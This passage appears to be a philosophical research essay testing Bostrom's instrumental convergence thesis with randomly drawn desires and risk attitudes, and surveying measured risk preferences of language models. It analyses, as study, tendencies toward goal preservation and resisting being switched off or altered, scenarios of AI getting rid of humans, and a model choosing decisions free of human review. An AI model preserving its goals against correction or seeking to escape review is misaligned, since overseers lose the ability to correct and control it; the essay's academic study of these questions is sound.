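# Instrumental convergence when both desires and attitudes to risk are drawn at random

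## Random desires, expected utility and attitudes to risk

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Someone who wants to build a cathedral and someone who wants to breed orchids could both use money, and both need to stay alive long enough to succeed. The idea comes up most often in discussions of artificial intelligence, where people would like to predict what a future system will do even if they don't know its goals.

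Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, offers a way to test the idea. One can draw an agent's desires at random, assume that it chooses rationally given those desires, and check whether it makes some kinds of choice more often than others. Choosing rationally has usually meant maximizing expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some philosophers and economists reject that rule and think a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst or the best outcomes, depending on its attitude to risk. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires presumably knows nothing about its attitude to risk either, so a second version of the test draws both at random.

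### Bostrom's thesis and a way to test it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of instrumental convergence in 2014. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so a broad spectrum of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five things on his list are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He combined this argument with the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent of any intelligence could have any desires, and concluded that existential catastrophe looks like the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine.

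Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that resources, technology and the rest would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their projects, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Predicting behaviour requires the second claim, which Gallow tests.

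He begins with worlds. A world is a complete way that things might turn out, for all the agent knows, and there are finitely many of them. A desire function D gives each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies the agent's desires. The agent's desires are "sampled randomly" if the numbers meet these conditions:

- every D(W) has the same expected value, μ;
- each D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount;
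- the values are independent, so that learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives no clue to how much it likes the others.

Each value must also have a continuous distribution, a technical condition that rules out ties. Some results need the stronger assumption that all the values come from one normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Gallow then says that the desires are "sampled normally".

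For each act A, P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. The expected utility of A is the sum of P_A(W) times D(W) over all worlds. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should work out P_A when its choice is evidence about things it cannot cause, but on all the main views the agent maximizes a sum of this form, so the results do not depend on which view is right. An act counts as a convergent means, in a deliberately weak sense, if the agent is more than 1/n likely to choose it from n acts.

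Whether an agent can prefer a gamble to every certain act depends on how much detail the worlds contain. In a small-world decision, two different acts can lead to the same world. Suppose that for every world there is an act certain to bring it about, and there is also one gamble that might bring about any of them. No desires make the gamble better than every certain act, because one of the certain acts brings about the agent's favourite world. In a grand-world decision, the worlds record which act the agent chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. An agent may then prefer the gamble to everything else, for instance because it likes not knowing what will happen. Gallow mostly works with grand worlds. Real agents can care about what they do as well as what results, and an agent that wants to keep calculating digits of π may not want to stop to take over the planet.

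### What random desires make more likely

The first result, Gallow's Proposition 3, is negative. In any one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one act as another, provided the two acts have different distributions over worlds. For example, in a choice between an act that protects the agent's life and one that ends it, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This pairwise neutrality holds because the difference between the two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric draws and is therefore symmetric around zero. It holds in both small worlds and grand worlds.

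When there are three or more acts, they need not be equally likely to have the highest expected utility, even though either act in any pair is equally likely to have the higher one. The probabilities depend on how widely each act's expected utility varies. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility has the same standard deviation as that world's value, σ. If it leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of two independent values. Averaging makes extreme values less likely, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.71σ. For an even chance among four worlds, it is 0.5σ. In general, the standard deviation is σ‖P_A‖, where ‖P_A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and an act with a larger ‖P_A‖ "leaves less to chance".

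An act whose expected utility has a wider spread is more often the best option and more often the worst, but only being the best matters to the agent's choice. So if desires are sampled normally and the decision is a grand-world one, the agent becomes more likely to choose an act as that act leaves less to chance, with the other acts held fixed (Proposition 4). The effect can be modest. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow gets probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent, where a random choice would give each act about 33 percent.

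It is hard to derive Bostrom's list from this. Cognitive enhancement seems, if anything, to leave more to chance, since an agent cannot easily foresee what a smarter version of itself will do. Survival may also leave more to chance if the agent's continued existence makes history less predictable.

By Proposition 5, an agent with random desires facing a grand-world decision among n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given act. The act has an even chance of beating the first alternative. If it does, that is evidence that its expected utility is high, which can only help against the next alternative, so each further comparison multiplies the probability by at least one half. The lower bound is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four, but for ten it is only 1 in 512, which is too low to rule out much.

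### Choosing in stages

All of this concerns single decisions. When one choice leads to another, the answer depends on how the agent treats its own future choices, and decision theorists have two main models of this. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later step no longer looks best when it comes. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want to do later and picks the best first step given that prediction. An agent that can bind itself to a plan, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute chooser whichever decision theory it follows.

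Gallow illustrates the difference with a game in which a new prize appears each day. The agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and the agent's values for the five resulting worlds all come from the same distribution, each prize has a one in five chance of being the favourite. A resolute agent compares five plans, four of which begin with waiting, so it waits on the first day with probability 80 percent. A sophisticated agent compares today's prize with the best of the four it could take later, and also waits with probability 80 percent. Other things being equal, both kinds of agent lean toward acts that leave them more choices later.

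That is not a preference for staying alive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and that it faces the same choice each time it survives. More plans begin with playing than with taking the safe option. Gallow concludes that, with normally sampled desires and other things equal, a resolute agent is much more likely to play than not. A sophisticated agent has a weaker version of the same tendency.

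The last tendency does match an item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. The agent may care about the change itself, so a with the old desires and a with the new desires are different worlds. Changing its desires gives it one particular world, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. When the values of all three worlds come from one distribution, each is the highest a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires in two cases out of three. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in this example. He expects the mechanism to carry over to many other decisions, but does not claim that it holds in all of them.

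He argues that the tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe. An agent can be more likely to choose one act than another without being likely to choose it. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. It is also unclear whether the tendencies make an agent more or less likely to get rid of humans. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them depends on how they respond, which could leave a great deal to chance. Deliberating agents also tend to force decisions on each other, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. The preference for keeping one's desires looks more worrying, since an agent that has it may resist being switched off and altered. Even there, he argues, the outcome would depend on the particulars of the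 decision, so empirical work is needed on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

### An objection about first steps

One reply to Gallow's forum draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, concerns what pairwise neutrality means. The commenter imagined an environment with a million time steps, in which the state of the world is a list of a thousand numbers and most actions make small edits to the list. One action improves technology, so that later edits can be ten times as large. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two complete sequences of actions, but almost every *best* sequence could still start by improving technology. The commenter argued that we therefore can't use a claim about single plans to determine which first steps random desires tend to favour.

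This is right as a point of logic. Suppose there are ten plans, each certain to lead to its own world, with values drawn from a common distribution, and nine of them begin with the same step. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but the best of the ten begins with the shared step 90 percent of the time. The prize game has this structure, and Gallow's account of it relies on counting the plans that begin with waiting. Earlier in the exchange, when the commenter had only described the environment, Gallow said that power-seeking plans are more numerous, which makes it likelier that one of them is best, but also less predictable, which makes each of them less likely to be best. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's example.

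The commenter also offered a tighter version of the example, in which the world is deterministic and improving technology leaves the number of available actions unchanged, so neither effect applies. If every complete history of the world gets its own independent value from a common distribution, and equally many histories follow each first action, then each first action is equally likely to begin the best history, and the bigger changes that technology allows don't help the agent. They help only if similar histories tend to have similar values, because an agent that can move further from where it started can then reach values that differ more. The commenter had proposed drawing desires from a Gaussian process, a standard way to draw a random function that allows nearby points to have correlated values. Part of the disagreement about power is therefore about whether the values of different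 histories are independent.

Other readers objected to independence because worlds share features, so an agent that likes one world should be expected to like similar ones. That seems true of any agent anyone is likely to meet. One reader went further and called a randomly selected goal arbitrary, arguing that the only non-arbitrary distribution over an AI system's goals is the one its actual training produces. Another suspected that the model does not correspond to reality. Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, in an effort to be charitable to the thesis, and asked what he should use instead. That is a fair question, and independence at least assumes nothing about which features of worlds agents care about, though it is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast of what agents will desire.

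These objections concern the desires. The other half of the model is the rule that turns desires into choices. Gallow told the same reader that his assumptions about this rule were not unusual: "It's just standard expected utility theory."

### Why some theorists reject expected utility

Expected utility theory is standard but contested. Most people would rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. The theory allows this preference, but can explain it only by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who both take the sure $50. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself something than risk ending up with nothing. The theory's explanation fits Alice. Under the theory, the same explanation has to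 be applied to Bob, although his reason concerns the gamble as a whole and not what any sum of money is worth to him.

The explanation matters even though Alice and Bob make the same choice. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the expected utility explanation has odd consequences for other choices. If an expected utility maximizer would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, but hardly anybody would refuse all such bets.

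The classic difficulty is due to another economist, Maurice Allais, who asked people to make two choices. The first is between

- L1: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing;
- L2: an 11 percent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.

The second is between

- L3: an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and a 1 percent chance of nothing;
- L4: $1 million for certain.

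Most people choose L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. L1 and L2 have nearly the same odds of winning, but L1's prize is much larger. In the second choice, a sure million seems too good to put at risk. But no assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. Preferring L4 to L3 means that u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅, which contradicts the first inequality.

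A defender of expected utility can say that most people are irrational here. Another defence is to redescribe the outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses along with its critics. Getting nothing after passing up a sure million comes with regret, so "nothing" in L3 is a worse outcome than "nothing" in L1, and the contradiction disappears. Critics usually object that with enough redescription, any choices will satisfy the theory.

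Drawing desires independently at random also won't give an agent a steady attitude to risk across decisions. In a grand-world decision, each world includes the act chosen, so "getting nothing after refusing a sure million" is a separate world with its own value. Because that value is drawn independently, it will sometimes be low, making the agent look regretful, and just as often be high. If some agents do have a steady attitude to risk, the model must represent it separately.

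### Risk-weighted expected utility

An agent that reasons about means and ends must decide what it wants and judge how likely each act is to bring it about. Buchak argues that it must also decide how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better, and that more than one answer can be rational. Her theory represents this third judgement by an increasing risk function r, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, which turns probabilities into decision weights.

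To value an act, list the worlds it might lead to from worst to best, W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Start with the value of the worst. Then add each step up to the next world, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = D(W₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[D(W₂) − D(W₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[D(Wₙ) − D(Wₙ₋₁)]

This is the act's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, like r(p) = p², improvements the agent has only a small chance of getting are weighted by less than their probability, and the agent is risk-averse. If r is concave, the agent is risk-seeking. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the formula is identical to the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. Quiggin used it to describe how people choose, whereas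 Buchak uses it to explain how they may rationally choose.

For an agent that values each dollar equally, the worst outcome of the coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth 0, and there is a ½ probability of getting 100 more.

- With r(p) = p, the flip is worth 0 + ½ × 100 = 50.
- With r(p) = p², it is worth 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25.
- The dual of a risk function is 1 − r(1−p), which for p² comes to 1 − (1−p)². At p = ½ this is ¾, and the flip is worth 75.

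The dual turns a risk-averse attitude into an equally strong risk-seeking one. Here, the two valuations are equally far from 50, one below and one above. The attitude can also determine whether an agent takes a bet. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the example of an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. This bet is worth 50 under expected utility but −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25 under r(p) = p², so the risk-averse agent would decline it. For the risk-seeking agent with the dual function, it is worth −100 + ¾ × 300 = 125.

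An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values a gamble at the expected lower of two independent draws from it. The lower draw reaches a given level only if both draws do, and if one draw reaches that level with probability p, both do with probability p², which is the weight r puts on the step up to that level. For the coin flip, both draws come up 100 a quarter of the time, which gives 25. The same holds for gambles with more outcomes. Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and 4 with probability ¼. The formula gives 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375, against an ordinary expectation of 2. The lower of two draws is 1 with probability 12/16, 2 with probability 3/16 and 4 with probability 1/16, which also averages 1.375. The dual function, 1 − (1−p)², is the probability that at least one of two draws reaches the level, so an agent with that function values a gamble at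 the expected *higher* of the two.

In *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016) use the expected best and worst of two draws, alongside variance, to measure how risky a gamble is. They connect the two-draw measures with quadratic weighting of probabilities. They apply their weights to the probability of getting *at most* a given amount, so the risk-averse functions are the concave ones. The expression 1 − h(1−p) translates between the two ways of describing the same agent.

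REU theory permits the Allais choices. With r(p) = p², the relevant weights are r(0.10) = 0.01, r(0.11) = 0.0121 and r(0.99) = 0.9801. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1, and $5 million utility 2. Then L1 is worth 0.02 and L2 is worth 0.0121, so the agent takes L1. L3 is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.9901 and L4 is worth 1, so the agent takes L4. Any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same choices. An agent who values every dollar equally would assign $5 million a utility of 5, and would need a more strongly curved risk function to choose L4. Allais-type preferences can therefore reflect caution in both the utilities and the risk function.

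Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy her axioms, they determine its risk function uniquely and its utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Desires and attitude to risk are then separate facts about an agent, so it makes sense to draw them separately.

Under REU, an agent's preferences can change partway through a decision with more than one stage. Suppose the agent just described has an 89 percent chance of receiving $1 million. In the other 11 percent of cases it gets to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing L4, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing L3, so beforehand the agent prefers the plan of taking the million. If it reaches the choice, however, the million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it now prefers to gamble.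 A resolute agent sticks to its plan and takes the million anyway. A sophisticated agent foresees that its preference will change and would give up a little, if it could, to remove the second choice. An expected utility maximizer never has this problem, because its comparison on reaching the choice (u₁ against 10/11 of u₅) is its earlier comparison multiplied by a constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of REU regard this inconsistency over time as the main argument against it, and they add that such an agent may turn down free information.

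For random desires, though, the important difference already appears in a single coin flip between two worlds. An expected utility maximizer gives each world a weight of ½, whatever it wants. An agent with r(p) = p² gives ¾ to the world it likes less and ¼ to the world it likes more, and which world is which depends on the draw of its desires. Expected utility is linear in the desires because it is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the act. Gallow adds up independent draws with such weights both in his proof of pairwise neutrality and in his argument that agents lean toward acts that leave less to chance. In the prize game and the choice about keeping one's desires, the agent compares certainties, so no weights are involved. Which of these results depend on the linearity of expected utility?

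## What it means to draw an attitude to risk at random

To see which results depend on linearity, we need agents that differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their desires. Random desires already produce some variation in attitudes to risk, because an expected utility maximizer can be cautious, so it isn't obvious that there is anything else to draw at random.

### Caution without a risk function

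Under expected utility theory, an agent is averse to risk in money when each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose three worlds differ only in whether the agent ends up with $0, $50 or $100, and their values are drawn independently from one symmetric distribution. The agent prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100 if the value of the $50 world is higher than the average of the other two, which by pairwise neutrality happens half the time.

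Many of these agents prefer less money to more, but among those that prefer more, half are still cautious and half are bold. This is because we can turn an agent's desires upside down and then swap the values of $0 and $100 to get a set of desires that was equally likely to be drawn. The agent still prefers more money to less, but a cautious agent becomes bold and vice versa.

Random desires therefore produce many agents that are averse to risk in a given choice, but hardly any that are averse to it in every choice. Suppose the values come from a uniform distribution and we again keep only the agents that prefer more money to less. Four evenly spaced amounts give three steps in value. All six orderings of these steps by size are equally likely, and each step is smaller than the last in only one of them, so one agent in six is risk-averse throughout. With eleven amounts there are ten steps,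 and the share falls to 1 in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. A population that is consistently averse to risk in money would need desires that are not independent, but it would not need a risk function.

### Three accounts of what the attitude is

People mean more by caution than curved utility, as the case of Alice and Bob suggested. Bradley and Stefansson (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, make the same point with Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who won't swap his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He is neutral about risk but has no use for a second copy.

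Buchak concludes from cases of this kind that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire. We try to adjust our beliefs to fit the world, and we try to change the world to fit our desires. On her view, the risk function has neither role and instead measures how an agent structures the pursuit of its aims, which favours drawing r separately.

Bradley and Stefansson agree that curved utility is not enough, but they think attitudes to risk are desires. Someone who values money linearly and still prefers a sure $5 to a bet worth $5 on average wants the world to be one where they hold the $5. As with other desires, they will try to bring that about, in this case by declining bets and hedging the ones they have. On their view, the person cares about the chances of the outcomes as well as which outcome finally happens.

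Bradley and Stefansson extend Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which agents have desires about propositions and the desirability of a proposition is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true. They add propositions about chances, such as "the chance of winning $100 is one half". Standard expected utility theory adds a condition called Linearity, which says that the desirability of a lottery is the sum of the desirabilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Linearity expresses the idea that nobody should care what the chance of an outcome was once they know whether it came about. Bradley and Stefansson regard this as a claim about what is worth caring about, which an agent can reject without being inconsistent.

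They also derive something that looks like a risk function. It is a curve showing how desirable each chance of winning $100 is, on a scale where no chance is 0 and certainty is 1. Their framework doesn't require the curve to have a particular shape, or to be the same for different goods. Their example is a gambler who maximizes expected winnings at the casino but takes no risks with his health. The curve covers some cases that REU theory doesn't. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. Most people will pay more for a bet on the fair coin. The probability of winning is ½ either way, so the two bets have the same REU. But the fair coin guarantees a half chance of winning, while the other coin gives either a full chance or none, and an agent can prefer the half chance.

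A third response is to redescribe the outcomes. Richard Pettigrew has defended this as a way for expected utility theory to accommodate the preferences Buchak describes. One way to do it is to adjust the value of each world for the riskiness of the act that led to it. With r(p) = p², a coin flip between worlds worth 0 and 100 has an REU of 25, which is 25 less than its expected utility. Subtracting 25 from the value of each world gives −25 and 75, which average 25. An agent that maximizes the expectation of these adjusted values makes the same choices as the REU agent.

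As noted earlier, independent draws don't give agents a steady attitude to risk, and the adjusted values show what is missing. Suppose the original desires are normally sampled and every agent has r(p) = p². For a coin flip, the adjustment then subtracts a quarter of the gap between the two worlds from the value of each. The average gap between two normal draws is 1.13σ, so each adjusted value has a mean of about μ − 0.28σ, while the value of a world that an act brings about for certain still has mean μ. This violates Gallow's first condition. If half the agents have p² and half have its dual, the decreases and increases cancel out on average and every mean is μ again, but the values are no longer independent. The two worlds of one coin flip have a correlation of 1/9. Two worlds from separate coin flips have a correlation of about 0.07, because the same agent's attitude has adjusted both.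 So even someone who thinks that attitudes to risk are just more desires can't get them by drawing every value independently, and has to choose a pattern of dependence, for example by choosing a distribution over risk functions.

### Independent desires about chances

Bradley and Stefansson's view suggests a more radical draw, in which we give the agent a separate value for every chance distribution over worlds and draw all of these values independently from one distribution with standard deviation σ. The values of a certain outcome, a coin flip between two worlds, and an even chance among four worlds then all have standard deviation σ. In Gallow's model, the coin flip and the four-world lottery had narrower spreads, 0.71σ and 0.5σ, because the agent averaged over worlds. Here the agent likes or dislikes each lottery as a whole, so there is no averaging. If three acts lead to three different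 lotteries, each act is best exactly a third of the time, and the tendency to leave less to chance disappears.

It comes back if one assumes that a different set of values is independent. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, the desirability of a lottery is the average desirability of its outcomes, where each outcome includes the fact that it came about through that lottery. If one draws the values of these more specific outcomes independently, the lottery's value has standard deviation σ‖P‖, as in Gallow's model.

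There are also intermediate cases. Let the value of a lottery be its expected utility plus an extra term for how the agent feels about those particular chances, drawn independently with standard deviation τ. The variance is then σ²‖P‖² + τ². It makes a difference whether a certain outcome gets an extra term too. Bradley and Stefansson assume for convenience that $100 and a chance of 1 of getting $100 are equally desirable, but they say their theory doesn't require it. The standard deviations, in units of σ, are:

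| What the agent values | Certain outcome | Coin flip | Even chance among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds only | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Each lottery as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worlds, plus an extra term for every lottery (τ = σ) | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Worlds, plus an extra term only where something is left to chance (τ = σ) | 1 | 1.22 | 1.12 |

In the third row the tendency remains but is weaker. In the last row it partly reverses, because both gambles now have a wider spread than the certain outcome. So assuming we know nothing about the agent's attitude to risk doesn't settle whether agents tend to leave less to chance.

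If an agent's values for different lotteries are drawn independently, it is as likely as not to prefer a 60 percent chance of its favourite world to a 61 percent chance, with its least favourite world as the alternative in both cases. That preference violates stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see why we should expect it of a capable agent. Buchak notes that an increasing risk function rules it out. However, such a function also gives the agent the same attitude to risk for all worlds, so the model can't represent a gambler who is careful only about his health. That limitation seems acceptable for a first attempt.

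### Constructing the draw

We first draw the agent's desires D(W) as before. We then draw one risk function r from some family, independently of the desires, and the agent uses it for every act. Knowing what an agent wants therefore gives no clue to how it treats risk. We don't need to adjust the family to μ or σ, because adding a constant to all the desires, or doubling them, doesn't change the REU ranking of acts.

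Gallow draws only desires at random, as does Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which studies power-seeking with random utilities. The families below are simple constructions for drawing attitudes to risk at random, and are not published proposals.

The natural standard of even-handedness is duality. If each of an agent's desires D(W) is replaced with 2μ − D(W), and its risk function with the dual, the new agent ranks acts in the opposite order. A family of risk functions is therefore symmetric if replacing every function in it with its dual leaves their probabilities unchanged.

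The simplest symmetric family is a coin flip between some r and its dual, for instance p² and 1 − (1−p)². The dual of the dual is r again, so swapping the two leaves the distribution unchanged. At p = ½ the two weights are 0.25 and 0.75, which average ½. But every agent has an equally strong attitude to risk, and none maximizes expected utility. One can fix this by drawing the strength first, say a power k ≥ 1, and then flipping a coin between pᵏ and 1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

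A richer family uses random curves. Each curve is built from three numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which are sorted to give r(¼), r(½) and r(¾). Straight lines join these points, starting from r(0) = 0 and ending at r(1) = 1. The family is symmetric, because replacing each number x with 1 − x gives an equally likely draw and turns the curve into its dual. The average curve is that of expected utility, since the sorted numbers average ¼, ½ and ¾. A curve is risk-averse throughout only if each of its four steps up is larger than the last, which happens in one ordering out of 24. Another one in 24 is risk-seeking throughout, and the other 22 are risk-averse over some probabilities and risk-seeking over others.

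The number of points matters too. The standard deviation of r(½) is about 0.22 with three points and about 0.05 with 99, so with 99 nearly every agent is close to expected utility. Asking for "a random increasing curve" therefore doesn't specify how far the typical agent should be from expected utility.

The third family looks just as fair but isn't. Let r(p) = pᵏ, with k and 1/k equally likely. An agent with p² and an agent with √p are not mirror images, even though squaring and taking the square root undo each other. At p = ½, their weights on the better world are 0.25 and about 0.71. For symmetry around the expected-utility weight of 0.5, the second weight would have to be 0.75. The average is therefore about 0.479 instead of 0.5. With k = 5, the weights are about 0.03 and 0.87, and the average drops to about 0.451.

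The mistake is easiest to see on a graph. The curves p² and √p are reflections of each other in the diagonal, which swaps probabilities with weights. To get the dual of a curve, we instead rotate it by a half-turn about the centre of the square. This swaps the best outcome with the worst, and only this operation exchanges caution with equally strong boldness.

The direction of the bias depends on the gamble. Suppose a gamble leads to one world with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, and the agent may prefer either one. With k = 2, the average weight on the better world is 0.163 if it is the unlikely one and 0.879 if it is the likely one. These average 0.521, which is above one half. For normally sampled desires, agents drawn from this family therefore value a coin flip at about 0.024σ below μ on average, and the 0.1/0.9 gamble at about 0.024σ above it. These differences are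 small, but they rule out an exact claim that random agents are as likely to prefer one act as another. Adding the duals of p² and √p and making all four functions equally likely removes the bias.

### Whether ignorance supports symmetry

Tarsney draws utilities with permutation symmetry, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability of a set of utilities unchanged. He argues that if we know nothing about the agent's final goals, we have no grounds for favouring one outcome over another. One might argue similarly that we have no grounds for expecting caution over boldness, so r and its dual should be equally likely.

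Duality is not quite parallel to Tarsney's permutation symmetry, which only relabels outcomes we can't tell apart. We do understand the difference between caution, which gives extra weight to the worst outcome, and boldness, which gives it to the best. Gallow's condition that desires are symmetric around μ is a closer parallel because it treats good and bad as mirror images, which permutation symmetry does not. Someone who accepts Gallow's condition on grounds of ignorance seems to have the same reason to accept duality. Someone who finds such a symmetry arbitrary for desires should also find it arbitrary for risk.

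As with other arguments from ignorance, what seems even-handed here can depend on how the possibilities are described. Someone who had thought of risk functions only as powers of p could sincerely regard pairing the exponents k and 1/k as the even-handed choice. I think duality is preferable to the alternatives because it matches a feature of choice (reversing the desires reverses the ranking) and doesn't depend on how the function is written. But this argument doesn't settle how strong the attitudes are, and it stops being relevant once there is evidence about the agents in question.

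### Measured attitudes in people and language models

For people there is a good deal of evidence, and it doesn't look like a fair coin flip between caution and boldness. Bradley and Stefansson report median cash equivalents from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, meaning the sure sums that people found as good as various chances of $100:

| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
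| Cash equivalent | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

If people valued every dollar in this range equally, these numbers would be the values of the risk function itself, such as r(0.05) = 0.14 and r(0.5) = 0.36. The curve lies above the diagonal for small chances and below it for large ones, so it is neither convex nor concave. This shape accounts for people's tendency to gamble on unlikely gains and play safe with likely ones, and to do the reverse with losses. For a 95 percent chance of losing $100, the better outcome has a 5 percent chance and gets a weight of 0.14, so the gamble is worth −$86, which is better than a sure loss of $95. A 5 percent chance of losing $100 is worth −$22, so people would pay well over the expected loss of $5 to avoid it.

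The curve isn't its own dual either. For that, r(p) and r(1−p) would have to add up to 1, but they add up to 0.92 when p is 5 percent, 0.77 when it is 25 percent, and 0.72 when it is 50 percent. The median person leans toward caution. But as Bradley and Stefansson stress, the data show only how people trade money against chances, so part of this lean may come from curved utility.

The studies of language models have the same ambiguity. The largest, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or none. It varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked each question 50 times, and estimated the point at which each model switched from the coin flip to the sure amount. Because the amounts go up in whole tokens, the estimate for a risk-neutral model is about 9.5. The estimates were 7.57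 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

Some current models treat the same gamble differently depending on who gets the tokens:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

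Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are closer to neutral because they increasingly just calculate the expected value. Earlier models also moved toward neutrality when they could reason before answering or could see all the options together, which fits. Opus 5 is the main exception. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, and its answers to repeated questions varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens against at most 0.04 for the other three frontier models in that test. (The text of the paper calls Opus 5 "more stable", but on this measure a larger number means less stable.)

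One scenario offered a model the right to make 14 decisions in every 100 without human review, or a coin flip between 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that was the real reason, which the researchers say is unclear, the choice reflects the model's desires and not a risk function.

Every gamble in the study had even odds, so at best it measures r at one point, and the study did not try to separate attitudes to risk from the value of extra tokens or dollars. One result does help separate them. The study scaled a gamble up from an average payoff of $10 to $10 million, keeping its proportions fixed. An REU agent that values every dollar equally would give up the same percentage of the average payoff each time. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5 percent to about 15 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from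 10 to 24 percent. A fixed risk function with linear utility can't produce that increase. Perhaps the models have curved utility, or a habit of being careful when the numbers are large.

Other studies fit different models of choice and don't agree on one. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that versions of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice, gave the best fit for eight of nine models. But its estimates of loss aversion, the weight given to losses relative to equal gains, were 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped one small model's preferences among gambles with three outcomes, and neither expected utility nor prospect theory reproduced the map. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two older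 OpenAI models the demographic details of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked them to predict each person's choices among lotteries. The predicted choices were more risk-averse than the participants' actual choices. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures how strongly a model's decisions respond to the danger it perceives in a situation, and separately how far they lean toward caution or boldness. This broader notion of attitude doesn't translate into a risk function.

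This suggests that a realistic distribution would be asymmetric, with many agents near r(p) = p, some cautious ones, and rather few bold ones. It does not determine which distribution to use for an unknown future agent.

### A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

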